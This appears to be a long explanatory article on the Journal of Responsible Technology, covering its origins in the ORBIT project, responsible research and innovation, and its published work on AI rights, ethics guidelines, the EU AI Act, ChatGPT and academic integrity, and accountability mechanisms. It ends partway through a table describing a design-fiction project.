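# The Journal of Responsible Technology's published work on AI ethics and governance

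## The journal's origins, aims and approach to AI

The *Journal of Responsible Technology* is a peer-reviewed journal about how people develop, deploy and use digital technologies, and how they could do so responsibly. Elsevier has published it since 2020. Its articles are free to read, and authors or their institutions pay for publication. The editors invite work from computing, engineering, law, philosophy and the social sciences. The journal's most common topic is the ethics of artificial intelligence.

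Authors in the journal reach their conclusions about AI in different ways. Some argue from legal or philosophical premises. Others devise a method and try it on a case, interview developers, survey the public or review earlier research. An argument about what the law should require cannot support the same kind of claim as a study of what programmers do. The founding editors recognized this difficulty early and asked authors to state explicitly how they had reached their insights.

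Two other journals have confusingly similar names. The older *Journal of Responsible Innovation* launched in 2014, according to *Responsible innovation scholarship*, a retrospective on the journal's first ten years. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, publishes the *ACM Journal on Responsible Computing*.

### From ORBIT to Elsevier

The journal grew out of ORBIT, the Observatory for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT (information and communications technology). ORBIT began in January 2017 as a five-year project with money from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public research funder. The universities of Oxford and De Montfort led the project, which was headed by Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, and Bernd Stahl, who then directed De Montfort's Centre for Computing and Social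 Responsibility. The project page, University of Oxford's *ORBIT*, lists its services as policy advice, training, consultancy, project assessment and an online community for researchers.

ORBIT also started the *ORBIT Journal*, which Margherita Nulli, a member of its staff, described as newly launched in the summer of 2018. In *Building a better IT future*, Nulli explained that the project needed a community of interested scholars, and that the journal was to give them a place to discuss the role of computing in society. In *RRI in Industry*, an editorial from that year, Stahl (2018) observed that ideas about responsible research had come from publicly funded science, although much innovation happens inside private companies, and set out what those ideas could mean for such companies.

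In 2020 the project's leaders prepared for the end of the grant. ORBIT says its successor, a not-for-profit company called ORBIT-RRI Ltd, was incorporated that year. The company's members are the two universities and three directors, and it earns its income from training and consultancy. As part of the same reorganisation, the journal moved to Elsevier and became the *Journal of Responsible Technology*. ORBIT still describes itself as an academic partner of the journal, so they remain linked, at least formally.

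### Responsible research and innovation

Responsible research and innovation (RRI), the approach that gave ORBIT its name, also shaped the journal. Under RRI, researchers are expected to anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on their aims, engage the people their work affects and respond to what they learn. These four activities come from a 2013 framework by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten. The EPSRC adopted a version that replaces "respond" with "act", giving the acronym AREA.

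Nulli illustrated the idea with robots that infer a person's mood and react to it. Developers mainly build these robots for benign purposes, such as easing loneliness. Anticipating means asking, before the robot is on sale, what will happen to the data it stores about its owner, who will have access to them, and what might happen if people started treating the robot as a human being. Reflecting means questioning the team's own purposes and assumptions, including whether the robot should have a male or a female voice. Engaging means discussing these questions with the people affected, perhaps older people who live alone and their carers. Responding means changing the design based on their answers, for instance by storing less data.

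RRI's proponents have themselves described many of its well-known weaknesses, most fully in *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age*, which Jirotka, Stahl and three colleagues published in 2017. Research does not follow a predictable path from laboratory to product. Citizens of a democracy rarely agree on which innovations are desirable. Organisations can misuse public engagement for their own ends, and RRI reflects values that not everyone shares.

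The article drew on interviews between 2011 and 2013 with British computing researchers, students, funders and professional bodies, who raised further difficulties specific to their field. Some thought it inappropriate even to try to predict the effects of computing research, because these depend on what users and companies later do with the results. A programmer can also write and release software, and see it spread widely, within a day and with little oversight. And because many people each contribute a small part to a system, it is hard to say who should answer for what it eventually does, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

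Jirotka, Stahl and their colleagues responded by making the framework more detailed and claiming less for it. They listed four aspects of a project (product, process, people and purpose) to which researchers should apply the four activities, with guiding questions for each. They also gave up on a universal definition of responsible conduct and expected only better-informed debate and better decisions. This more modest aim is sensible, but it makes RRI hard to test. A team can go through all four activities conscientiously and still release a harmful product, and a defender of RRI can fairly reply that nobody promised otherwise. Evidence from particular projects is therefore important, and some of it has appeared in the journal itself. *Navigating the labyrinth of RI through a practical application* (Zhao, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reports on using the AREA framework in a cross-disciplinary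 research project.

### The founding editorial

The journal's first statement of purpose, *The Need for Responsible Technology* (Jirotka and Stahl, 2020), appeared online on 1 July 2020, ahead of an opening issue dated October. It began with the old philosophical idea that if ethics is about human flourishing, one can ask how technology promotes or hinders it. It committed the journal to no particular ethical, social or political position. Its topical examples included Edward Snowden's disclosures about state surveillance, Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in politics, and the British government's recent abandonment of its own contact-tracing technology for Covid-19.

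They asked future authors to consider how technologies come about and whom they serve. Their questions included what parts people, technologies, institutions and the environment play in shaping the world, who or what drives particular agendas, and which trade-offs between competing interests explain what we observe. They used AI to show why such questions are hard. Digital technologies are what the philosopher James Moor called "logically malleable", meaning that people can adapt them to uses their makers never had in mind. Facial recognition can support disabled people, which almost everyone welcomes, but it also has bitterly disputed uses in commerce and war.

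Jirotka and Stahl offered as a starting point an idea from Stahl's earlier work, that responsibility is "a network of closely intertwined relationships". The network includes existing responsibilities and new ones that arise with a technology. With facial recognition, for example, the company that trains the system has duties to the police force that buys it, the force has duties to the people it films, and a regulator has duties to both. An advantage of this view is that nobody has to look for a single culprit. The drawback is the problem of many hands again, since each member of the network can blame the others.

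The editors left machines almost entirely out of the network. "Responsible technology", they explained, does not imply that a technology can bear responsibility. They considered whether artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) might one day do so interesting but "currently a marginal question", not least because existing technology was "nowhere near having the capabilities that would be required". They wrote this in mid-2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and as far as their judgement rested on what machines could do then, it was bound to need revisiting. Their preference for studying how people design and use technology would make sense even if machines became far more capable.

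The editors insisted in the editorial that papers offer practical insights. They agreed with the adage that nothing is more practical than a good theory, but denied that every theory is practically relevant, and they invited research on how to tell which theories are. They also wanted papers free of jargon, with concepts explained for readers from other disciplines.

Later descriptions of the journal keep the practical emphasis but differ in breadth. The Responsible Technology Institute, a research group at Oxford, places RRI in computing and related technologies at the centre of the journal's scope. The publisher's current description is broader and includes sustainability, social inclusion and cultural differences around the world. It also invites literature reviews and unusual formats such as design fiction, which explores a technology through imagined products or stories.

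### A shared vocabulary

One recurring term in the journal's work on AI is "socio-technical system", which means a technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it works. A hiring system, for example, includes the algorithm, the recruiter who reads its scores and the company policy on when to overrule them, so an error may lie in any of the three.

Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain a system's conduct and answer for its consequences. It is narrower than responsibility in the editors' sense, and one can see it as an attempt to assign particular duties to particular members of the network. The 2017 article had emphasised care and responsiveness to the public more than accountability. The journal soon gave accountability its own special issue and, in the call for papers (Responsible Technology Institute's *Special Issue of the Journal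 of Responsible Technology*), asked for concrete mechanisms. One such mechanism is the algorithmic audit, a structured examination of an automated system against stated technical, legal or ethical criteria.

The criteria come from sources with very different legal force. AI ethics guidelines are published principles for developing or using AI, and they are usually not binding. The EU AI Act is a binding regulation that the European Union adopted in 2024, and the duties it imposes depend mainly on how risky a system's use is. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or other content in response to a request. It featured little in debates about responsible computing when the journal began.

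### Who pays

The *ORBIT Journal* was "platinum" open access, free for both readers and authors. The new journal, published by Elsevier, is "gold" open access, so reading is still free but authors pay an article publishing charge. Jirotka and Stahl explained the move to Elsevier by saying that their small team, with few resources, had struggled to keep up with modern peer review, and that they thought a professional publisher could secure consistent quality.

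They acknowledged that the decision was contentious, particularly among their own readers. Open science is one of the "keys" of RRI, the themes under which the European Commission promoted the approach, and a charge can exclude authors who have no institution to pay it. The editors responded with waivers. The only beneficiaries they named were researchers in countries eligible for Research4Life, a programme that gives poorer countries access to academic publications. This partly answers the objection, but it does less for an independent scholar or an employee of a small charity in a rich country, whose perspective a journal about engaging affected people has reason to want. The current charge is about $1,560 before taxes, discounts and waivers, according to an estimate in Journal Metrics' profile of the *Journal of Responsible Technology* (2026).

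### Editors, output and citations

Jirotka and Stahl were the first editors-in-chief, and the original editorial board had 29 scholars, according to Temple University (2020). Steven Umbrello, a philosopher of technology, became managing editor on 1 July 2021, and TU Delft's entry for the *Journal of Responsible Technology* gives no end date. These sources do not establish who runs the journal at the end of 2026. Umbrello's 2026 biography at 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, lists two other journals that he edits or co-edits but not this one, so he may have left. Stahl has been at Nottingham since October 2022, according to the University of Nottingham's page on Bernd Stahl. He co-wrote a 2023 editorial for the journal, *Responsibility of/in digital transformation*, with Zimmer, Jarvelainen and colleagues, but guest editors also write editorials, so this does not establish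 that he was still an editor-in-chief.

The journal is small but growing. Journal Metrics, which uses the open bibliographic database OpenAlex, counts 7 works in 2020, 14 in 2021, 33 in 2022, 14 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. These totals include some editorials and book reviews. Of 88 works from 2021 to 2024, OpenAlex classifies 31 under the ethics and social impacts of AI and 9 under the next most common topic.

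Its articles are cited fairly often. In August 2026 Journal Metrics gave the journal a score of 3.7, meaning that its works from 2023 and 2024 were cited an average of 3.7 times each in 2025. That average covers only about 42 works, so a single article with 40 citations would raise it by almost a full point. A more reliable sign is that 38 of the 88 works from 2021 to 2024 rank in the most-cited tenth of comparable publications worldwide. That comparison still depends on automatic sorting by field, which seems imperfect, as OpenAlex counts cognitive neuroscience among the journal's fields. Citations also measure how much attention an article has received rather than how good its argument is.

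### Special issues

Some articles reach the journal through special issues, for which guest editors choose a theme and publish a call for papers. In 2024, for example, the Maastricht philosopher Danielle Shanley posted a call to AoIR's mailing list for "Coded Ethics", an issue on human decisions in AI development. Authors had from 30 July to 30 September to submit manuscripts through the journal's usual online system, where they selected an article type reserved for the issue. The guest editors planned to announce acceptances on 20 December.

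The journal's themes can move away from its founders' practical concerns. According to CEFET/RJ's listing, the call for "Interdisciplinary Perspectives on Future Technologies, Technoculture, and Posthumanity", which had a deadline of 28 February 2025, opened with advances that augment human abilities, from biologically embedded devices to generative AI such as ChatGPT.

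## Legal and conceptual arguments about AI guidelines, rights and regulation

Rowena Rodrigues's *Legal and human rights issues of AI* (2020), a broad legal survey published in the journal's first year, lists ten issues: algorithmic transparency, cybersecurity vulnerabilities, bias and discrimination, lack of contestability, legal personhood, intellectual property, adverse effects on workers, privacy and data protection, liability for damage, and lack of accountability. These issues differ in kind. Discrimination is a harm in itself, whereas a lack of transparency matters mostly because it hides other harms. Legal personhood has no obvious victim and is a doctrinal question about whether the law should ever treat an AI system as a person that can own property or owe damages.

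For each issue, Rodrigues sets out the existing solutions and the problems they leave unsolved. Pär Segerdahl, who edits Uppsala University's Ethics Blog, highlights her argument that human rights treaties are relevant to most of the ten issues, even though they do not mention AI. If she is right, the gap is usually that a right exists but nobody has worked out how a person could use it against an automated decision.

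### Vulnerability and the right to contest a decision

Rodrigues uses the idea of vulnerability to connect the ten issues. Lawyers usually sort problems by branch of law, so discrimination lawyers handle a biased hiring tool while privacy lawyers handle the data it collects. Asking who is vulnerable shows that both problems affect the same job applicant. It also widens the range of responses. As Segerdahl reads Rodrigues, governments should reduce AI's bad effects, help vulnerable communities become more resilient, and tackle the causes of their vulnerability. Some of those causes, such as poverty, existed long before AI.

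The idea of vulnerability is less helpful for setting priorities. Almost everyone is vulnerable to some AI system, and a regulator with a small budget still has to choose between protecting job applicants and protecting patients. The idea probably works best as a way to check whether the people who most need a proposed remedy could use it.

Lack of contestability means that people cannot effectively challenge a decision. To take an example that is not Rodrigues's own, suppose a welfare agency uses software to score claims for likely fraud, and stops a woman's payments because her score is high. The immediate harm is that she cannot pay her rent. She also cannot see which facts raised her score, so she cannot point out that one of them is wrong.

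The claimant's case involves the right to a fair trial, with due process, and the right to an effective remedy. Dushi examines both rights in connection with AI tools for the courts in *Human Rights in the Era of Automated Decision Making and Predictive Technologies*. A letter inviting the claimant to appeal does little to protect either right if nobody will tell her what she is appealing against.

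European law offers partial remedies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone and requires safeguards, typically a chance to put one's case to a person. An agency might try to avoid this by having an official approve every score. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, adopted four years after Rodrigues wrote, adds a right to an explanation of the role certain high-risk systems played in a decision.

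However, an explanation does not restart the payments. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a framework for assessing AI governance, proposes four questions about any rule: who is affected, what harm the rule tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the harm. The last question is the difficult one here because the claimant needs someone with the power to overrule the agency. Thinking about vulnerability also suggests that the agency could keep paying her during the appeal, since a claimant without savings may lose her home if a ruling takes six months.

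Legal reasoning like this can establish that a right applies and that the available remedy is incomplete, but not how many claimants wrongly lose payments or whether those who appeal tend to win. Its conclusions also become outdated quickly when the law changes, and Rodrigues acknowledged that the area needs constant re-evaluation.

### The dispute over ethics guidelines

Governments and companies published AI principles while lawyers looked for gaps in the law. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports more than 600 AI policy recommendations, guidelines and strategy reports. Deutsche Telekom and the Vatican each have a set of guidelines. The best-known arguments about these guidelines appeared outside the *Journal of Responsible Technology*, but they explain why many of its authors turned to audits and to studies of what organisations do with principles.

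Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mapped the guidelines that existed at the time and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. They also found that the guidelines differed substantially on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they concerned and how to implement them.

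The consensus on AI principles may be weaker than it appears. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Computer Weekly that two people can both value fairness and have very different ideas of what it is. One employer might call a hiring tool fair if it applies the same threshold to every applicant, while another might require it to select men and women at similar rates. Wachter added that principles also conflict with each other, so somebody eventually has to trade transparency against privacy or explainability against accuracy.

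Guidelines have offered little help with such choices. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a review of 22 major guidelines by the AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 82% of them, and accountability in 77%. Only one included any notes on how to apply its principles technically, and it had just a few limited ones.

Vague principles are hard to enforce, and often nobody is responsible for enforcing them. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise on difficult questions under its AI Principles, such as facial recognition. It dissolved the council nine days later, after people inside and outside the company criticised its membership. Because the principles were Google's own, no outsider could insist on a replacement. Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical commitments that improve a company's image without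 changing its conduct.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi sees a related problem between states. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, he describes an excess of principles, declarations and advisory bodies with no binding authority and no common hierarchy. He thinks this excess is as significant as the regulatory gap that people usually complain about.

Critics also question whose values the guidelines express. Hagendorff found that most of the authors were men. Emmanuel Goffi, co-founder of the Global AI Ethics Institute, has criticised "universalist" AI ethics, which assumes that one set of principles suits every culture. A drafting committee's composition makes some omissions more likely, though it does not show that the principles are wrong. Solidarity and social inclusion appeared in only half of the documents Hagendorff reviewed, which may reflect who wrote them but could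 have other explanations.

Defenders of guidelines reply that critics misunderstand what guidelines are for. Guidelines supply principles to direct and constrain people's actions, they argue, and a company that ignores them is itself at fault. Defenders also point out that some guidelines already include the practical measures that critics propose as alternatives. Guidelines can also inform later legislation. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published non-binding ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the preamble to the AI Act cites their seven principles.

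The first reply is only half convincing. If almost any organisation can endorse a document without changing its practices, the document is partly at fault. The point about legislation is stronger, but it supports guidelines only as a step towards law.

### Six questions about regulation

Legislators who want to turn principles into law have to decide what the law will cover and who will enforce it. Liao, Haykel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Complexities of AI and Digital Governance*, offer six questions for analysing their proposals, under the name "5W1H". Each question comes with a set of possible answers:

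| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What does the regulation cover? | Data, algorithms, whole sectors or levels of risk |
| Why is it needed? | For ethical reasons, to secure compliance with the law, to correct market failures or to serve the national interest |
| Who regulates? | Government, industry or stakeholders from the public |
| When? | Early (upstream), late (downstream) or throughout a system's lifecycle |
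| Where? | Locally, nationally or internationally |
| How? | Through binding rules ("hard" regulation) or non-binding ones ("soft" regulation) |

One can apply the questions to Article 50(2) of the AI Act (again, this illustration is not from Liao and colleagues). The provision requires companies that provide systems for generating synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it is artificial.

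The "what" question is hard to answer for Article 50(2), because the provision covers a type of output regardless of the data or algorithm that produced it or the sector where it ends up. Risk level is the closest answer, since the Act treats the risk of deception separately and attaches lighter duties to it than to high-risk uses. The "why" question is easier. Regulation answers both an ethical objection to deceiving people and a market failure, because viewers often cannot tell a real video from a synthetic one and the company that made the generator has little commercial reason to help them.

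Which authority regulates an AI system depends on who built the underlying model. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission's AI Office has sole authority over systems built on general-purpose models (models that people can adapt to many tasks) if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. So the AI Office would supervise a chatbot that a large developer builds on its own model, while a national authority would normally supervise one that a small firm builds on somebody else's model.

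The provision applies upstream because a provider has to build the marking into the system before anyone sees the output. On "where", the EU sits between the national and international levels, and its rules also apply beyond its borders. Article 2, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers who place systems on the EU market wherever they are established. On "how", the duty is hard law supplemented by soft law. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Commission has published guidelines on Article 50 and that the AI Office has developed a voluntary code of practice on marking.

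The exercise is useful because it reveals details such as the divided supervision, which somebody reading Article 50 alone would miss. But "who" in this framework means who regulates. None of the six questions directly covers who has to comply, or what a person can do after an unmarked fake has deceived them. The four questions in *Between Niti and Nyaya* are better suited to those issues.

Journalists have long used the six question words as a checklist, and other researchers had already applied them to the same part of the Act. *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (2024) describes two workshops, in December 2023 and January 2024, on Article 52 of the draft Act, which became Article 50. Researchers from law, the social sciences, computing and design used the words to generate questions about what the draft would mean for people who produce and consume media. Liao and colleagues add the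 sets of answers, so the value of their framework depends largely on how complete those sets are.

Liao and colleagues used the framework to compare the AI Act with US regulation. They describe the Act as comprehensive and risk-based, and the US approach as fragmented and sector-specific. This is reasonable as a first description, but "risk-based" needs qualifying. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that legislators added general-purpose AI models to the Act during the negotiations, and argues that this category is inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. The objection is understandable, since duties for these models apply because the models can do many things, before anybody knows how a particular customer will use them.

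General-purpose models also fit the 5W1H framework awkwardly, because they belong to no single sector and their risk varies with their use. The framework's four listed answers to "what" include neither these models nor AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They could be placed under "algorithms", but that would lose most of what distinguishes them. It is unclear how far the journal's other articles from 2025 and 2026 deal with agents.

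### When the AI Act applies

Parts of the Act now apply later than they would have when Liao and colleagues published their comparison in September 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

| Date | What happens |
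|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions, definitions and AI literacy rules apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply, including Article 50 on transparency, and enforcement starts |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions apply to systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; the extra time for some older systems under Article 50(2) ends |
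| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I |

The start dates for the rules on both kinds of high-risk AI system have changed. The rules for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2027 as the original date for AI in regulated products.

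Officially, the rules were delayed so that the standards and support measures needed to clarify them would be in place first, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported when negotiators reached a provisional deal. This is fair, since a company can hardly show that it meets an unfinished standard. But the delay disadvantages people like the welfare claimant in the earlier example. The Act classes software that decides who is eligible for public benefits as high-risk, and she would have to wait another 16 months for the main duties on its makers and users to apply.

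Article 50(2) is in force, and since 2 December 2026 it has also covered generators that were on the market before August.

### ChatGPT and academic integrity

*ChatGPT and the rise of generative AI* (2023) is much narrower in scope than these debates about regulation. In it, Damian Eke, then at De Montfort University, asked whether ChatGPT threatened academic integrity. The commentary appeared online on 20 February 2023, less than three months after the chatbot's release.

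Eke took academic integrity to be a commitment to six values: honesty, trust, fairness, respect, responsibility and courage. A student who uses ChatGPT to write an essay and submits it as original work violates them. He compared this with contract cheating, in which students pay somebody else to write their essays, except that ChatGPT was free and available to everyone, and a student could try several prompts and choose the best result. He was less sure that the practice counted as plagiarism in the sense of stealing intellectual property, because it is hard to say whose property the student has stolen. His argument does not depend on this, since presenting the text as one's own is dishonest either way.

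Eke identified four obstacles to responsible use of ChatGPT. The integrity policies of universities and publishers did not yet cover its unacknowledged use, and there was no agreed way to acknowledge it. Nobody had a reliable tool for detecting AI-written text. OpenAI had released a classifier, but called it imperfect and warned against using it as the main basis for a decision. The fourth obstacle was that many institutions in poorer countries could not afford even ordinary plagiarism software, so Eke feared that ChatGPT would worsen an existing cheating problem there.

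Eke nevertheless rejected a ban as unsustainable. He wanted universities to train staff and students, define unacknowledged use as dishonest, and help develop affordable detection tools. He said users should record the date and the prompts, and quote no more than a paragraph. He also suggested assessing the thinking behind an essay as well as the essay itself, with more oral exams. He wanted an oral interview to become a major part of the assessment for programming courses.

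Eke's evidence was mostly news reports, academics' first impressions and early trials in which ChatGPT passed law and business exams. This supports his claim that the chatbot *could* undermine academic integrity, but doesn't show how many students were cheating, which hardly anyone could have known in February 2023. His conclusion that unacknowledged use is dishonest doesn't require such data. However, his recommendations depend on what detectors can do and how students behave, and some of those facts have since become clearer.

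Efforts to detect AI-written text have been the least successful. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act instead requires providers to mark the text when it is generated, which could eventually give poorer universities a cheaper way to check essays. A student can still remove many such marks by paraphrasing, or use a model whose provider ignores the rule.

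Publishers have done more of what Eke asked. Karazin University's *The policy on the use of AI*, which cites Elsevier's policy for authors, requires authors to disclose their use of AI and forbids them to list it as an author. It is stricter than Eke's proposal in one respect, because it lets authors use AI in their writing only to improve readability and language, whereas Eke accepted using a chatbot to generate ideas and text that the user then perfected.

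The technology has also changed since 2023, when Eke worried about a chatbot that could help students with basic questions on data structures and algorithms. Today's systems can write and test a whole program with little help, so a student may submit working code without understanding any of it. That strengthens his case for oral interviews, though interviewing every student takes far more staff time than marking submitted code.

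## Methods for accountability and responsible innovation, tried on cases

Some of the journal's authors have designed methods for putting proposed legal or university requirements into practice and tried them on particular systems, including an Austrian tool for profiling unemployed people and an imaginary network for tracking food allergens.

### The special issue on accountability

The *Journal of Responsible Technology* issued a call for papers on accountability mechanisms in 2021, with submissions open from February to June. According to its *Special Issue on Accountability Mechanisms in Socio-Technical Systems*, research on transparency and responsibility was already broad, but researchers seldom discussed concrete mechanisms in detail and rarely evaluated those already implemented. The five guest editors wanted authors to isolate the mechanism within each system so that readers could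 compare mechanisms and debate how well they worked.

Two articles from October 2021 fit this theme closely and probably came from the call. One presents a method for tracing software failures to their causes. The other, by Florian Cech of TU Wien, is about who can demand an explanation from whom. Cech was also one of the guest editors. Editors often contribute to their own special issues, but when they do, later evaluation by outsiders is more valuable.

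### Finding the cause of a failure

Ibrahim, Kyriakopoulos and Pretschner (2021), in *Causality-based accountability mechanisms for socio-technical systems*, start from the premise that no designer can list every permitted interaction in a large system, so some invalid ones will get through. An earlier paper from the same group, *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019), gives a reason: once a program has an interface that other programs can call, its makers no longer control what connects to it. So its makers need to prepare for failures as well as try to prevent them.

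Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that anyone can build accountability into a system as a single technical property. They work from the bottom up and design a separate mechanism for each goal. One might explain failed payments, for example, and another might trace leaked customer records. Each should help people find the root cause of one type of event so they can repair the fault and assign blame.

Two related works fill in how such a mechanism operates: a talk, Pretschner (2019), in *Causal Models for Accountability*, and a dissertation, Ibrahim (2021), in *An Actual Causality Framework for Accountable Systems*. Together they suggest this sequence:

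1. Choose the type of event that the mechanism should explain.
2. Build a causal model, a set of equations stating how each event in the system depends on others.
3. Monitor the running system, and protect the logs against tampering.
4. After a failure, enter the logged facts into the model.
5. Compute which of those facts caused the failure, and use the answer to decide on repairs and blame.

The fifth step requires a definition of "cause". The group uses *actual causality*, which concerns one particular event. Whether oversized queries tend to crash databases is a general question, whereas actual causality is about whether this query caused this crash. Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues, in *Actual Causality Canvas*, take the definition from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In its modified version, a fact is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

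- The fact and the outcome both really occurred.
- If the fact had been different, the outcome would not have occurred, provided that one may hold some other facts as they really were.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it would meet the first two conditions.

The proviso in the second condition matters when there is a backup cause. *Efficient Computation of Actual HP Causality for Accountability* (Ibrahim, 2019) illustrates this with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, so a simple "but for" test would wrongly exclude her throw as a cause.

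The same structure can arise with two software services. Suppose an online shop has a recommendation service and a search service, and each sends the shop's database a query large enough to crash it. The recommendation query arrives first. The database goes down, and the search query never reaches it. Three equations describe the case:

- The recommendation query crashes the database if the recommendation service sends an oversized query.
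- The search query crashes the database if the search service sends an oversized query *and* the recommendation query has not already crashed it.
- The database goes down if either query crashes it.

An investigator can now change one fact at a time:

| Fact changed | Fact held as it was | Does the database go down? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation query is a normal size | None | Yes, because the search query crashes it instead |
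| Recommendation query is a normal size | The search query did not crash the database | No |
| Search query is a normal size | Any or none | Yes, because the recommendation query still crashes it |

The second row shows that the oversized recommendation query is an actual cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed gives that result for the search query, so the search query is not an actual cause.

This answer identifies the cause correctly but doesn't fully show what to do next. The search team made the same mistake, so an engineer who repairs only the recommendation service can expect another crash. Blame depends on further facts, such as whether anyone had told the two teams about a size limit. Whoever writes the model's equations also partly determines who can be found responsible. This model has no variable for the database team's decision to accept queries of any size, so the calculation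 could never identify that decision as a cause.

The calculation can also take a long time. Each service in the example has only eight sets of other facts to hold fixed, but with 30 other yes-or-no facts there would be more than a billion. Ibrahim describes the general problem as worse than NP, a class that includes many problems with no known fast solution. So the group used SAT solvers, programs that are good at checking whether a complicated logical formula can be true.

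Ibrahim and colleagues tried the whole approach on a system built from microservices, small programs that each do one job and communicate over a network. They considered this design representative of modern complex systems. They concluded that the approach was effective and general enough to work with different accountability goals and mechanisms.

A single case can show that the parts of a method work together, but it is much weaker evidence that the method works in other settings, especially since microservices suit this method unusually well. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025), which also applies actual causality to microservices, notes that their failures often come from identifiable interactions among a few services. It also notes that the connections between services change while the system runs, which makes it hard to reconstruct which service depended on which. If the model of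 these connections is out of date, the method could identify the wrong service as the cause. To measure how often that happens, researchers would have to plant known faults in systems built by other teams and count how often the method identifies the right cause.

Experts have scrutinized the definition of causality itself, and Halpern refereed Ibrahim's dissertation. But the case study is about software, while the article's title refers to socio-technical systems. If a hospital's scheduling program fails because a manager cancelled the staff training, the logs are unlikely to contain the manager's reasons.

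### Actors, forums and audits

Cech (2021), in *The agency of the forum*, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, because knowing the cause of a failure is of little use to people who cannot make anyone respond to it. In the political scientist Mark Bovens's widely used definition, the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament or a single user who wants to know how a program reached a result.

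Cech's framework, called A3 (for Algorithmic Accountability Agency), divides the accountability process into four steps and considers what the actor and the forum can do at each. It came out of a comparison of EnerCoach, an energy accounting system, and AMAS, a system that the Austrian Public Employment Service developed to profile unemployed people.

Cech's dissertation, *Algorithmic accountability* (2022), describes both cases more fully and shows how differently they went. For EnerCoach, Cech used interviews, code reviews and an (auto-)ethnography, a form of close observation that can draw on the researcher's own involvement. He found problems with the transparency of the system as a whole and with explaining particular results afterwards. Stakeholders then helped design measures against these problems, and Cech evaluated how well the measures worked. For AMAS, he and his collaborators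 analysed more than 134 internal and public documents and found similar gaps in transparency and explanation, along with bias and discrimination.

EnerCoach is the stronger case because a diagnosis led to changes and someone checked the results, although the same person had organised the changes. Cech developed the framework by comparing EnerCoach and AMAS and then demonstrated it on the same two systems, so it was almost bound to fit them. An analysis of a third system by people who had no part in designing the framework would be more informative.

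Both studies also included parts of an algorithmic audit. Auditors may examine a system's code, training data or outputs, or the organisation's paperwork. Internal auditors can usually see all of these, while external auditors often have only outputs and public information.

The consequences of a failed audit depend on who ordered the audit. A regulator may be able to demand changes, and a company can act on its own auditors' findings or ignore them. Academic researchers like Cech can publish criticism but can't force anyone to act on it. The EnerCoach study led to changes because the people around the system helped design them. Like the welfare claimant, an unemployed person whom AMAS had misjudged would have needed a forum with power over the agency.

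Audits can also be useful without producing a verdict. In the *International Journal of Communication*, Geiger et al. (2024) criticise the common view that an audit should end with a certificate, after which stakeholders are expected to drop their objections. None of the audits they studied resolved the stakeholders' issue, but Geiger et al. suggest the audits could still count as successes because they opened wider negotiations over how institutions use algorithms. This is a reasonable defence of a public inquiry, but it would offer little to someone who had lost a benefit and wanted it back, and almost any failed audit could be called a success on the same grounds.

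### An allergen tracker that nobody built

Audits usually begin after a system has been built. Responsible research and innovation (RRI) asks researchers to think about consequences earlier, and Craigon, Sacks and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics by design*, tried to do so for a system that had been planned but not built. They came from five British universities and a private company, and their fields included food systems, design, ethics, computer science and chemistry.

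The group first met in February 2020 to discuss the ethics of sharing data in the food industry. Members soon discovered that their disciplines meant different things by words such as "transparency", so they chose a concrete example, an imagined system that would track allergens from producers to consumers. A data trust, an organisation that looks after data on behalf of its contributors, would collect information from across the supply chain, and machine learning would help to share it. Mistakes could kill somebody, and the system might also hold information about users' health.

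Members then wrote down their own ideas about this future and combined them in a workshop. They proposed seven "design fictions", made-up objects from the imagined world, and built four of them in teams of two:

| Object | What it showed | What it was meant to raise |
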